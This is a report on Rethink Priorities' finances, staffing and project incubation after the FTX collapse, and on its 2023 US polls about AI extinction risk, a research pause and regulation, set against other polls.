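# Rethink Priorities in 2023: funding after FTX, polls on AI risk, and the founding of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

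## Rethink Priorities and its money after the collapse of FTX

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a non-profit that researches how money and effort can do the most good. It is registered in California, but its staff mostly work remotely. It studies animal welfare, global health and development, and risks from artificial intelligence, and it surveys public opinion. Many of its funders and readers belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to choose causes by evidence and calculation. EA lost one of its largest sources of funding in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed. FTX's owners had paid for the FTX Future Fund, which made grants to projects meant to improve the long-run future. RP had taken FTX money and built some of its plans around the fund.

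Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded RP in 2018, after an earlier request for funding had failed. They put in $12,500 of their own and gave it six months as an experiment, according to kierangreig (2022), in *Rethink Priorities’ 2022 Impact, 2023 Strategy, and Funding Gaps*, the annual report that RP's Kieran Greig posted under that name. RP worked mainly on animals at first, because few people were doing careful research there. It had 16 staff in 2020, 28 in 2021 and 58 by the end of 2022. Part of that growth came at the request of people in the movement, who wanted teams on AI governance and on global health. By 2022 animal welfare and longtermism each took 36% of research time. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, for instance by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority; RP filed its AI work under it.)

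### Who pays for which research

About a third of the roughly 60 pieces of research RP worked on in 2022 were commissioned, meaning that a client set the question and received the answer, which often stayed private. The main client was Open Philanthropy, a foundation (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that was also RP's largest funder in 2023. RP's global health team depended on it heavily. Twelve of the team's fifteen projects in 2022 answered questions from Open Philanthropy, such as whether large cash prizes spur innovation, or how a year of severe depression compares with a year of life lost.

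RP chooses the rest of its research itself, and money for this research is harder to find. Its study of invertebrates is typical of how such projects get funded. When RP began asking whether insects and shrimp can suffer, it could pay for the research only with unrestricted funding, meaning donations that it may spend on anything. Once there was work for other funders to judge, the EA Animal Welfare Fund supported the research, and Open Philanthropy then made a larger grant tied to it.

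At the end of 2022, Rethink Priorities held $7.6 million that donors had restricted to particular uses, including $4.8 million for AI and longtermism, according to its *Financial Statements & Independent Auditor’s Report* for that year. A grant for AI research can't be spent on a study of shrimp, for example, so an organisation can hold millions and still be short of money for some of its work. Unrestricted donations came to $2.1 million in 2022, about a sixth of all revenue.

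### The FTX money and what became of it

The Future Fund reportedly granted RP $700,000 in March 2022. RP has not published the total it received from FTX and people associated with FTX.

On 23 November, twelve days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Rowe, Wildeford and Davis (2022), in *Rethink Priorities’ Leadership Statement on the FTX situation*, described RP as financially and legally stable. They planned no layoffs or pay cuts. They said that the General Longtermism, Surveys and Special Projects teams had based their strategies partly on FTX funding, for RP and for others in the movement. RP mostly paused hiring for all three teams, but continued a hiring round already under way in Special Projects, which does the administration for outside projects.

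The leaders had simulated the loss of FTX's money in an internal exercise in August 2022. They had also long treated promised cryptocurrency donations as less reliable than others when forecasting income. Rowe and colleagues said they ran the exercise because of the size of the funding and the ordinary failure rate of cryptocurrency ventures, and denied having inside knowledge. They conceded that they could have done more to share these assessments with the rest of the movement.

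RP's lawyers were meanwhile looking into clawbacks, which are demands by a bankrupt company's estate that recipients return money the company paid out before it failed. In its 2022 accounts, which the auditors signed in July 2023, RP disclosed that it had received contributions "directly and indirectly" from an entity in bankruptcy. It did not name the entity or give the amount. Management and the board saw no significant risk of a clawback, RP had received no notice of one, and it made no write-down.

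The later figures are hard to reconcile with that confidence. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor’s Report* (2025) show that RP returned $1.7 million to contributors in 2023 and $400,000 in 2024. RP closed 2022 with net assets of $10,376,130 but opened 2023 with $8,276,130. The $2.1 million difference equals the sum of the two repayments, so RP seems to have retroactively removed that money from its earlier accounts.

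RP did not name the donor there either, so the FTX clawback is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The FTX estate was collecting from dozens of non-profits without going to court, and an ordinary unspent grant would more usually appear as a cost in the year it was returned. If the inference is right, RP's FTX-related money came to at least $2.1 million, three times the reported Future Fund grant.

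### Spending, staff and reserves in 2022 and 2023

Rethink Priorities (2023) gave its own figures for the following year in a summary, which kierangreig (2023) also posted on 15 November 2023 as *Rethink Priorities’ 2023 Summary, 2024 Strategy, and Funding Gaps*. The table compares these figures, and those from the year before, with the audited accounts.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, as RP reported it | about $7.5M, with sponsored projects | about $11.4M, without them |
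| Spending, audited | $7.7M | $14.3M |
| Revenue, audited | $12.8M | $20.9M |
| Cash received from donors | $12.5M | $12.3M |
| Permanent staff at year's end | 58 | 72 |
| Full-time equivalents | 55 | about 70 |
| Unrestricted net assets at year's end | $2.75M | $0.98M |

The two figures in the top row cover different sets of projects. RP is the fiscal sponsor of outside projects such as Epoch, which forecasts AI development, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models. They operate under RP's legal entity, and RP receives their grants and runs their payroll. Greig included such projects in the $7.5 million for 2022, but RP left them out of the $11.4 million for 2023. RP's own spending therefore grew by somewhat more than the 52% difference between the two figures.

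RP's tax filing for 2023, summarised on ProPublica's *Rethink Priorities* page, has the same totals as the audit, as does the prior-year column in Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). These totals differ from those in RP's own report, though both show spending rising steeply. RP's report put its sponsored projects' 2023 spending at $5.1 million, and $11.4 million plus $5.1 million makes $16.5 million, about $2.2 million more than the tax filing shows. RP's figures were forecasts made in mid-November, which may explain some of the gap. RP also counts a sponsored project's money as its own only when it has the final say over how to use it, so some projects may be partly outside the accounts.

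Staff numbers also rose, from 58 to 72. RP reported 14 hires in 2023, which would account for the whole increase only if nobody left. The 14 may therefore be a net figure, and RP warned that the total could be slightly off. These figures show no sign of layoffs. In July 2024 RP gave its size as "60+ staff", which is consistent with 72 people and so isn't evidence that the organisation had shrunk.

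RP's expected reserves stayed the same while its spending grew by about half. It expected to end 2023 with assets of about $10.3 million, enough for about 11 months at $11.4 million a year. Greig had forecast the same amount for the end of 2022, when spending was $7.5 million a year and the money would have lasted more than 16 months.

Most of the reserves were also restricted to particular projects. Unrestricted net assets fell over 2023 from $2.75 million to $0.98 million, enough to cover about one month of RP's own spending. The $2.1 million that RP removed from its books would more than explain the drop if that money was unrestricted, but the published accounts do not show whether it was.

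Revenue rose 64% in 2023, but much of the increase had not yet arrived as cash. Under accounting rules, a grant counts as revenue when the donor awards it, and at the end of 2023 donors owed RP and its sponsored projects $7.0 million, up from $0.2 million a year earlier. Donors paid in slightly less cash than in 2022, while spending nearly doubled.

### How the plans shrank

In November 2022, after FTX collapsed, kierangreig described three scenarios for Rethink Priorities: staying the same size, growing by about 25% in 2023, or growing by 125% over two years, which meant hiring 30 to 40 people each year. A year later, the scenarios were no growth, growth of about 7.5% in the next year, or growth of about 15%.

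RP's growth in 2023 was close to the old middle scenario. Excluding Special Projects, which the scenarios did not cover, its staff grew 27%, from 52 full-time equivalents to about 66. In that sense, the contraction was in RP's ambitions for 2024.

The funding gaps in the two reports aren't comparable, so the smaller figures for 2023 don't show that RP's finances had improved. Greig gave gaps of $5.3 million to $13 million in 2022, depending on the scenario, while RP's figures in 2023 ranged from about $500,000 to $1.4 million. The 2022 figures were based on 18 months of reserves and the 2023 figures on 12, a difference of $5.7 million at 2023 spending. The 2022 figures also covered money from every funder and made no allowance for grants RP was likely to win or renew, whereas the 2023 figures covered only what RP hoped to raise from funders other than Open Philanthropy.

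### The appeal of late 2023

Around the same time, Wildeford wrote an unusually blunt fundraising appeal. He called it "a fight for RP to survive the way I want it to", meaning as an intellectually independent organisation that serves the EA community. RP wanted at least $110,000 from people giving less than $100,000 each, and it already had about $25,000.

Rethink Priorities (2023) warned that without more money it might do more private work for clients and less of its own. It might stop the EA Survey, its regular survey of people in the movement, which needed $60,000 for the next round. It would do fewer projects like its attempt to compare the capacity for welfare of different species. Teams would meet in person less often, and RP would spend a significant amount of the next year fundraising instead of doing its core work. RP also had a backlog of finished but unpublished research, including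 some 20 further reports on global health, and estimated that publishing each piece would cost between $1,000 and $10,000. Clients had often permitted publication but had not paid for the weeks of checking and rewriting this required.

Wildeford explained why the big foundations did not simply pay for RP's work. RP and its funders sometimes disagree about what is valuable, he said, and RP may be right. Large funders also tend to wait until an idea has matured, so someone else has to pay for the early attempts and the failures. Other work falls outside any one grant-maker's remit, or helps many groups a little but none enough for it to fund the work. For this reason, RP's comparison of different causes and each of its three surveys on AI had depended on individual donors and unrestricted funds. Some clients who valued the work were short of money themselves. The foundations also expected an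 organisation of RP's size to raise a decent share of its money from individuals, which helps it meet the public support test, the US tax authorities' check that a charity has a broad enough base of donors.

The argument about shared benefits is the most persuasive of these because it would hold even if every funder were generous and well informed. The argument from disagreement is a weaker case for giving, because a foundation that declines to fund a project may have judged it correctly, and Wildeford claimed only that RP was plausibly right.

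The accounts do not show that RP as a whole was at risk of closing. The $110,000 was about 1% of a year's spending, and RP had most of a year's money in hand. But it was more than a tenth of RP's unrestricted net assets, which were under $1 million and paid for the work Wildeford was trying to protect. The global health team's survival was under threat. RP sought $405,000 so that the team could spend six months finding clients beyond Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and wrote that the team was otherwise unlikely to last in its current form. RP's overall finances had improved by the end of 2024, when its unrestricted net assets were $4.7 million.

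The collapse of FTX only partly explains Rethink Priorities' (RP's) shortage of money. RP lost a donor and probably the $2.1 million it returned. Its team for launching new projects also lost its intended partner, and by the end of 2023 the team had given up looking for outside founders. RP also admitted that it had underestimated how much other funders would cut back at the same time.

Open Philanthropy's cutback was separate from the collapse of FTX. It had announced that its spending on global health and wellbeing, the part of its budget that includes farm animals, would be lower than it had expected, at roughly the level of 2021. GiveWell raised $355 million in 2023, down from $603 million in 2022. The whole fall came from Open Philanthropy, since GiveWell's other donors gave about $255 million, slightly more than the year before. The Future Fund had not been a major funder in that field,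 so the stock market is a likelier cause. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, and technology shares had been falling for most of 2022 before anyone doubted FTX. RP did not mention share prices in its appeal, and how much of the lower spending they explain is uncertain.

In November 2022, kierangreig listed avoiding dependence on a single foundation among RP's aims for the coming years, noting that RP would have to find money quickly if a funder withdrew. A year later, RP was still trying to reduce that dependence. It had a further reason to hurry because Open Philanthropy had based its own support partly on the belief that RP would find other funders.

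## The team for launching new projects, and why it stopped

The General Longtermism team was one of the three RP teams that had planned partly around FTX's money. RP started it in early 2022, under Linch Zhang, a researcher who had joined in 2020, to speed up the creation of "megaprojects". These would spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year and have a decent chance of reducing existential risk, such as a network of shelters to help humanity survive a catastrophe. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The plan made sense only if donors could fund projects of that size, and in early 2022 it seemed that they could.

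From January to November 2022, the team did about 54.5 person-months of full-time research, the equivalent of about five people working full time. It spent about $721,000, according to Zhang's account of the year for Rethink Priorities. About a quarter of this was a share of RP's operating costs, and most of the rest was pay.

### How the team looked for megaprojects

The team gathered a few hundred ideas from existing lists, experts and its own members. It threw out duplicates and ideas that were vague, unimportant or hard to scale up, which left just over 100. Two researchers, Marie Buhl and Renan Araujo, did most of the scoring. Using a weighted factor model, they rated each idea on its impact at full scale, tractability, risk of doing harm, cost, and fit with the team, then multiplied each rating by a weight for that factor's importance and added up the results.

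The team used these scores to help decide what to study next, picking ideas that scored well and some on which the scorers disagreed widely. It researched each idea for about ten hours in what it called a "speedrun". It had planned to do 20 speedruns before reviewing its progress, and had finished 13 when FTX failed.

A few ideas got longer studies. Jam Kraprayoon found a reasonably convincing case for using ultraviolet light to kill airborne germs indoors, and worked with the non-profit 1Day Sooner on a report for funders.

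The projects the team started were far smaller than megaprojects. Araujo co-founded Condor Camp, which ran a ten-day workshop for 13 Brazilian students, and Ben Snodin co-founded Pathfinder, a career service for experienced professionals that had taken on 110 people by the end of the year. Zhang looked for someone to lead the shelters project but found nobody who was an excellent fit. Zhang also posted online about Farpoint, a proposed forecasting centre that would give early warning of global crises. A strong candidate to lead it had responded, but the project still needed funding.

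### The change of plan in 2023

Zhang's rough guess in late 2022 was that the fall in technology shares and the loss of FTX had cut the funds available to effective altruism to about a quarter of their level at the start of the year. Most megaprojects now looked unaffordable. Zhang no longer thought that building shelters was worth the money, partly because of the drop in funds and partly because advanced AI now seemed likely to arrive fairly soon.

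But the team had begun to move away from megaprojects before the crash. It had found good small projects much more easily than good large ones, and some members preferred the small ones. People outside the team had criticised the "megaproject" label. The team also had enough money from sources other than FTX to last until the end of 2023.

The team spent the winter reconsidering its strategy. It seriously considered joining RP's AI governance team, but after three months every member still preferred to help launch new projects. Zhang, who had never wanted to be a manager, went back to research, partly for personal reasons. Snodin took over, and the team became the Existential Security Team (XST).

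In May, Rethink Priorities (2023) published the new strategy, which Snodin had mainly written. XST would spend 65% of its time on entrepreneurship, 25% on research into questions such as what kind of movement effective altruism should be, and 10% on whatever opportunities came up. It aimed to write five detailed project proposals by the end of June and launch one project by the end of October. The team would offer the proposals to a group of entrepreneurs that Mike McCormick was bringing together. It would also look for exceptional founders and then find projects to suit them. It hoped to employ one or two "founders in residence" for three to twelve months while they developed their own ideas.

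A month later XST dropped everything except incubation, which meant finding ideas, matching them with founders and supporting the new organisations. It also decided to work only on AI projects for the rest of the year. Most of its best ideas already concerned AI, and growing public awareness of AI risk seemed to have made such projects more tractable. Snodin hoped a narrower focus would let a small team build expertise and contacts.

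### From 300 ideas to one project

XST started with about 300 ideas and seriously considered 19, Snodin wrote in a retrospective that December. It compared them on likely impact, cost, risk of harm, how easy they were to try on a small scale, and how neglected they were, according to Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*. It then wrote memos on those that seemed good enough to launch.

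The team looked for founders for four projects, but ran a full, formal search for only one. That search produced the only founding team, which was due to start work in January 2024. Supporting founders was supposed to be the last stage of the process, so it had not properly begun when Snodin wrote.

XST also ran one project itself, in AI advocacy, which took about 0.4 FTE-years from June onwards. Snodin thought it had done some good, but he didn't name it or describe its results.

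The incubation work took about 2.5 FTE-years between April and December, plus about $65,000 in starting funds for the new project. Snodin gave no total cost, but at the team's 2022 rate of about $13,200 per FTE-month, the labour would have cost about $400,000, bringing the total for one launch to about $465,000. This is a rough estimate from the published figures, not RP's own, and it may be too low. Rethink Priorities spent about $1.1 million, or 10% of its 2023 spending, on existential security, but that included other work, such as Zhang's research.

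Snodin estimated that five people with similar skills could launch about two projects a year. The estimate uses the same ratio of one project per 2.5 FTE-years, so it is based on a single launch. XST aimed to launch one project by October and missed that date by only a couple of months. It fell behind on its other goals or gave them less priority, but Snodin thought those goals had been ambitious and saw the pace of work as only a modest reason for doubt.

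### What became of the project

The new project was meant to encourage university students worried about AI risk to go into US policy careers. According to *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, the project's page on the charitable funding site Manifund, its founders were Coby Joseph, who had started a university-based charity, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer with a background in climate and nuclear law. RP had picked them through a competitive hiring process, and they had never worked together. They had four to six months to design and run a pilot.

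Araujo awarded the project $25,000 through Manifund, disclosing that the idea came from XST and that Araujo's role included helping to oversee it. Araujo made the grant partly because other grant-makers could not decide before the January start. RP promised up to $50,000 to support the founders for up to four months, and was asking Open Philanthropy to pay their salaries.

The project may have become the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which runs courses and fellowships on AI law and policy. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* lists Vista among the projects RP supported in 2024. Granted AI, a directory of grants, names RP as the fiscal sponsor of Vista's fellowship, and RP was also the new project's fiscal sponsor. Vista's focus on law fits too, since Saxena is a lawyer and XST had been preparing a proposal to attract legal talent to AI policy. However,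 none of these sources explicitly connects Vista to the project.

If Vista is the same project, it has done well at raising money. Open Philanthropy's *The Vista Institute for AI Policy* records a recommended grant of $846,265, nearly twice the estimated cost of the incubation. Vista supported two research fellows in autumn 2024 and at least seven in autumn 2025, according to its listing on Granted AI. It is harder to know how many of its students will work in policy, or how many would have done so anyway.

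### Why XST gave up incubation

Snodin gave three main reasons for stopping: funding was scarcer than he had expected, AI projects were harder to incubate than others, and the pool of founders was weaker. These were his own views, not RP's, and he held most of them with fairly low confidence.

Snodin made his plans months after FTX collapsed, so the collapse can't fully explain his surprise about funding. He said conditions were worse than he had expected, even after allowing for the changes since mid-2022. Funders had a higher bar, took longer to decide and were more sceptical of incubation itself than he had realised. He also thought new projects were less valuable to the field when money was scarce. The shortage made it very difficult to pay for founders in residence or to hire people with more experience of starting organisations. XST had trouble funding its own work too, though Snodin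 admitted that it had not tried every possible source.

The difficulty with AI projects came partly from the team's decision in June. XST had been interested in experienced entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism, but they were a poor match for its new focus. Many AI projects have no product to sell and give little quick feedback, so ordinary business experience is less useful. Founders also need to know the field and care about extreme risks, because a badly run project could do real harm. Some of the ideas, such as new research agendas, needed an existing organisation to take them up more than they needed a founder. The team also knew less about AI than about some other risks. These problems would have remained even if FTX had survived, but Snodin still thought the June decision had been right.

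He acknowledged that his evidence on founders was the weakest. XST had run only one full search, and may have put off some of the best candidates because it could not offer them much financial security. Few of those it found had the knowledge of US policy careers it wanted. Yet several promising founders from within effective altruism had asked the team for help unprompted, and it had not been able to do much for them. Zhang had also failed to find a leader for the shelters project in 2022, when money was easier to get, but wondered whether more time and effort would have helped. Good founders may have existed, but few of them wanted, or were suited, to carry out XST's ideas.

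Snodin had also come to doubt the weighted factor model that the team had relied on since 2022. He thought it would have been better to find out what the leading people in AI risk believed was needed, or to learn one area well before choosing projects. At least once, the team investigated an area fairly thoroughly and thought it was neglected, then discovered that it was crowded. He advised anyone thinking of starting an incubator to consider founding something themselves first.

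FTX's collapse therefore explains why the megaprojects ended better than why incubation did. XST planned to run projects in-house instead of looking for outside founders by default, but its staff soon moved to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, RP's new think tank.

Snodin expected funding for AI risk projects to improve significantly within one to two years, and there are some signs that it did. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has since advertised an entrepreneur-in-residence post with about $150,000 of seed funding from partner funders, which is close to what XST had wanted to offer. The grant to Vista is another sign. But these two cases don't show how much money was available across the field.

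RP has returned to the idea, on a small scale so far. Its new AI Strategy team will support "the incubation of new projects and initiatives", according to Effective Altruism New Zealand's job advertisement *AI Strategy Team Lead*. Davis (2025) estimated that the team would spend $25,000 in 2025 and could use another $525,000 by the end of 2026.

### RP's other teams

RP started another team in 2023, Worldview Investigations, which studies how to choose between very different causes. It accounted for 11% of RP's spending that year, slightly more than existential security. The team finished the first stage of RP's work on comparing the welfare of different species, examined how a donor's risk aversion should affect the choice of causes, and built a model for comparing the cost-effectiveness of different causes.

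In his appeal for Rethink Priorities (2023), Wildeford asked for $200,000 to extend that model and warned that much of the team's work might not happen without more support. The team continued. In 2024, a donor's unrestricted gift paid for some of its otherwise unfunded research, according to Rethink Priorities (2024). Davis expected the team to spend about $825,000 in 2025.

The global health team also survived, though Wildeford had said it was unlikely to last in its existing form without new money. He had argued that it could do more good by helping large, ordinary foundations make moderately better grants than by refining the already careful choices of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. It is unclear whether RP raised the $405,000 he wanted for this plan. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — General Support (2024)* records that in January 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.1 million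 for RP's research programmes, including global health.

RP spent about $1.8 million on global health in each of 2023 and 2024. By late 2025 the global health team had worked for the Gates Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the kind of clients Wildeford had in mind, but it still had little freedom to choose its own questions. Only 5–10% of its time went to independent research. The team had hired three more researchers and planned to spend about $1.035 million in 2026 on a staff of eight. Open Philanthropy had agreed to match up to $400,000 of unrestricted donations through 2027.

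In 2024, Good Ventures, the main funder behind Open Philanthropy, decided to stop funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Open Philanthropy had paid for most of the RP animal welfare team's research on both over the previous 18 months. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but RP described its other invertebrate and wild animal projects as "at severe risk".

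RP as a whole did shrink that year. It expected to end 2024 with 61 permanent staff, down from 72 a year earlier, despite making eight hires. It projected spending of $10.3 million, down from $11.4 million. RP did not explain the drop in staff when it gave these figures, and it is not clear from them whether anyone was laid off.

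## The 2023 polls on AI risk, regulation and a pause

In 2023 RP also ran three studies of American public opinion on AI, without institutional funding. They were separate from its AI governance team's survey of specialists. Two public statements prompted many of RP's questions.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly, but said it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

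The other statement came from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. It was a single sentence, published on 30 May in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and it proposed no particular policy. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

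### The poll of April 2023

RP polled 2,444 US adults on 14 April, three weeks after the letter. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), Jamie Elsey and David Moss estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause on some kinds of AI research, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. RP told respondents that some technology leaders had signed an open letter for a pause, and briefly gave the view of other leaders who disagreed. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, and party made no clear difference. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every group RP examined.

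Support for regulation was higher. RP asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls which drugs and medical devices reach the market. An estimated 70% said yes and 21% said no. Democrats were more favourable than others.

Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. A few days earlier, the polling company YouGov had asked about extinction without a time limit, and 44% called it at least somewhat likely. Some of them may have been thinking of the distant future.

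RP also asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely, since people may attribute to others a view they are embarrassed to admit. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% who held the view. The gap could mean that some respondents understated their own fears, or just that they overestimated other people's.

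When respondents had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and climate change, asteroid impact and pandemics also ranked above AI. YouGov asked people to rate their concern about each danger separately, and AI ranked fifth of nine, with 46% at least somewhat concerned. These results are compatible, because someone can worry about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction.

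### From paid volunteers to a national estimate

RP recruited respondents on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. It advertised the survey only as being about "current attitudes", so that people with a special interest in AI would not seek it out. Respondents were paid £0.75 for about five minutes' work. Of the 2,523 who took part, RP kept the 2,444 who consented, answered the questions and passed two attention checks. RP set no quotas, so the sample could differ considerably from the country's population in age, education or politics.

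Post-stratification, the standard remedy for an unrepresentative sample, reweights the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 respondents have a degree. Support for a pause is 40% among the graduates and 60% among the others, so it is 48% in the whole sample. If only 40% of the population has a degree, the graduates should count for 40% of the result instead of 60%, and the estimate becomes 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 52%.

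RP adjusted for age, sex, race, income, education, party and state together. There were far more combinations of these traits than respondents, so most combinations had nobody in them. Elsey and Moss therefore used a multilevel regression, a statistical model that estimates how each trait is related to an answer and fills in sparse groups using information from similar ones. They used the model to make a prediction for every combination, then weighted each prediction by the combination's size in census data, supplemented with estimates of party membership from a large election survey.

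Reweighting only works if the people in the sample answer like other people with the same traits. Suppose that in the invented example, 60% of non-graduates who take paid surveys support a pause, but only 50% of all non-graduates do. True support is then 46%, and reweighting moves the estimate further from it, from 48% to 52%. Recruiting more people from the same website would not correct this error.

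RP could test one such difference, how often people used the internet. Including it in a separate weighting hardly changed the estimates. Where infrequent users differed, they tended to be more concerned about AI, so a sample of heavy internet users would probably not exaggerate concern for that reason. The test could not cover the roughly 7% of adults who never went online.

Experience with AI could also have affected the results. YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Prolific's members probably used such tools more than most Americans did. If so, RP's sample may have been more worried about extinction than the public was, and RP designed none of its adjustments to correct for that.

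### The poll on the CAIS statement

On 2 and 3 June, days after CAIS published its statement, Rethink Priorities surveyed a new sample of 2,503 people from Prolific about it and analysed the answers of 2,407. It estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It also asked whether people supported or opposed the statement, varying which question came first, and found that 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. Disagreement was most common among people aged 18 to 24.

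This time RP asked for the probability, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of people would say exactly zero. A minority who gave very high numbers pulled up the mean, and RP warned against using it alone to summarise public opinion.

Even the median depends heavily on the format of the question. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compared the 15% median with one of 1% from the pollster Public First in its overview *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). Public First had asked about the next hundred years and offered six answers to choose from. AI Impacts argued that people's true estimates, if they have any, must be much lower than 15% because people rank several other dangers above AI.

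That doesn't quite follow, because RP didn't ask for percentages for the other dangers, and people might have given even higher ones. But there is good reason to doubt that the answers reflect settled beliefs. In YouGov's April poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than the 46% who were concerned about extinction from AI.

### Why some people disagreed

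RP then asked another 1,101 people whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and why. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes. A comment could contain more than one theme.

The most common objection, in 36% of these comments, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. Only 8.8% argued that people would keep AI under control, and the same share pointed to AI's benefits.

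Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. These people might still have supported measures to make AI safer. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% compared with 27.8%). RP did not weight these results to match the population, and it cautioned that people may not know the real reasons for their views.

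RP released all three studies to the press on 28 September. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) misreports a figure from this last study, giving 7.9% as the share who thought AI was not yet a threat. In the study, 7.9% is the share who gave that reason and also said that other problems mattered more.

### How much the wording mattered

Other pollsters asked about a pause that year, and support ranged from about half to more than two-thirds. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults whether they were for or against "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The question began with a statement that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and it included no opposing view.

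The following week YouGov tested whether this had influenced the result. It randomly assigned 1,000 people to the original wording, a version without the introduction, or one that added the critics' argument that AI research could bring enormous benefits.

In July the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new advocacy group, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 voters. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes* reports that about half supported a legally mandated pause and a quarter opposed it. The exact question and figures are in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that AI Impacts updated until January 2024. The table's last column leaves out everyone who was neutral or unsure.

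| Poll (2023) | What the question described | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Six-month pause, with the letter's argument | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same wording | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | With the critics' argument added | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Six-month pause, no arguments | 57% | 22% | 72% |
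| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | Pause, with leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| AIPI, 18–21 July | "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% | 66% |

YouGov concluded from its experiment that wording had little effect. Each group had only about 330 people, so a spread of four points could be due to chance. Support also fell from 69% to 61% between the two polls even though they used the same wording, but the second asked different questions beforehand and covered only citizens.

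Elsey and Moss suggested that their more neutral question might explain why they found less support than YouGov. That can't be the whole explanation, because YouGov's version with arguments from both sides still found 60% support. RP also offered a neutral answer, which a fifth of its respondents chose, but support was lower than in YouGov's poll even among those who took a side. The different samples may account for the rest. RP was right that support exceeded opposition under every wording, but the size of the majority is much less certain.

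The answers within AIPI's poll are better evidence that phrasing matters, because they come from the same voters. Support fell as the proposals became more forceful. After reading brief arguments, 82% agreed that "we should go slowly and deliberately". Fewer wanted to slow the development and deployment of AI (72%), thought it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly (62%), or supported the legally enforced pause (49%). In Public First's survey that March, 24% thought that banning new AI research was a good idea.

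None of these pause questions described the letter's request, which was to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. A respondent who had not read the letter could take "some kinds of AI development" to mean almost anything.

Identical wording could also produce quite different results. In RP's poll, 59% of respondents agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 55% in a YouGov poll two days later and 70% in AIPI's. AIPI surveyed only voters and asked them about several other dangers from AI.

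The polls on regulation are just as hard to reconcile. In January 2023, before the release of GPT-4, Monmouth University polled 805 people by telephone using almost the same FDA comparison as RP, and found 55% in favour and 41% against. In September, VPA, a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, asked about "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence", without mentioning the FDA, and 62% were in favour (VPA 2023). The comparison with drug approval therefore doesn't seem to explain RP's higher figure.

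Monmouth's results differed even more on whether AI would do more good or harm. Only 9% of its respondents expected more good, compared with 48% in RP's poll. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile machines to mind.

### Did RP have an agenda?

AI Impacts included RP's first two polls in its list of 45 high-quality surveys, but noted beside each that RP "may have an agenda" and might publish only results it liked. The concern was reasonable because RP had a team working on AI policy and another trying to launch projects to reduce existential risk, and Elsey and Moss said that their estimates could inform advocacy.

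Their published methods largely answer it. They disclosed who had paid for the poll, how they recruited people and how they weighted the answers, and they published the questions with the full range of responses. They added an opposing view to the pause question and reported less support than YouGov had found. RP also published several results that were inconvenient for anyone campaigning on AI risk, including that 4% named AI as the most likely cause of extinction and 48% expected more good than harm from it. Elsey and Moss also warned that more extreme positions might have little mass appeal.

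Selective publication is harder to rule out. Rethink Priorities disclosed that it had left three questions from its June poll out of the report, but didn't say what they were. The study of people who disagreed also reads in places like advice to campaigners, suggesting, for example, that spreading AI safety advocates' arguments more widely might increase public support. These are reasons for caution about RP's choice of questions and its interpretation, but they don't show that the published figures are wrong.

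AIPI was much more open about its aims. Its *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* described the organization's core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns and wants regulation.

### Agreement without urgency

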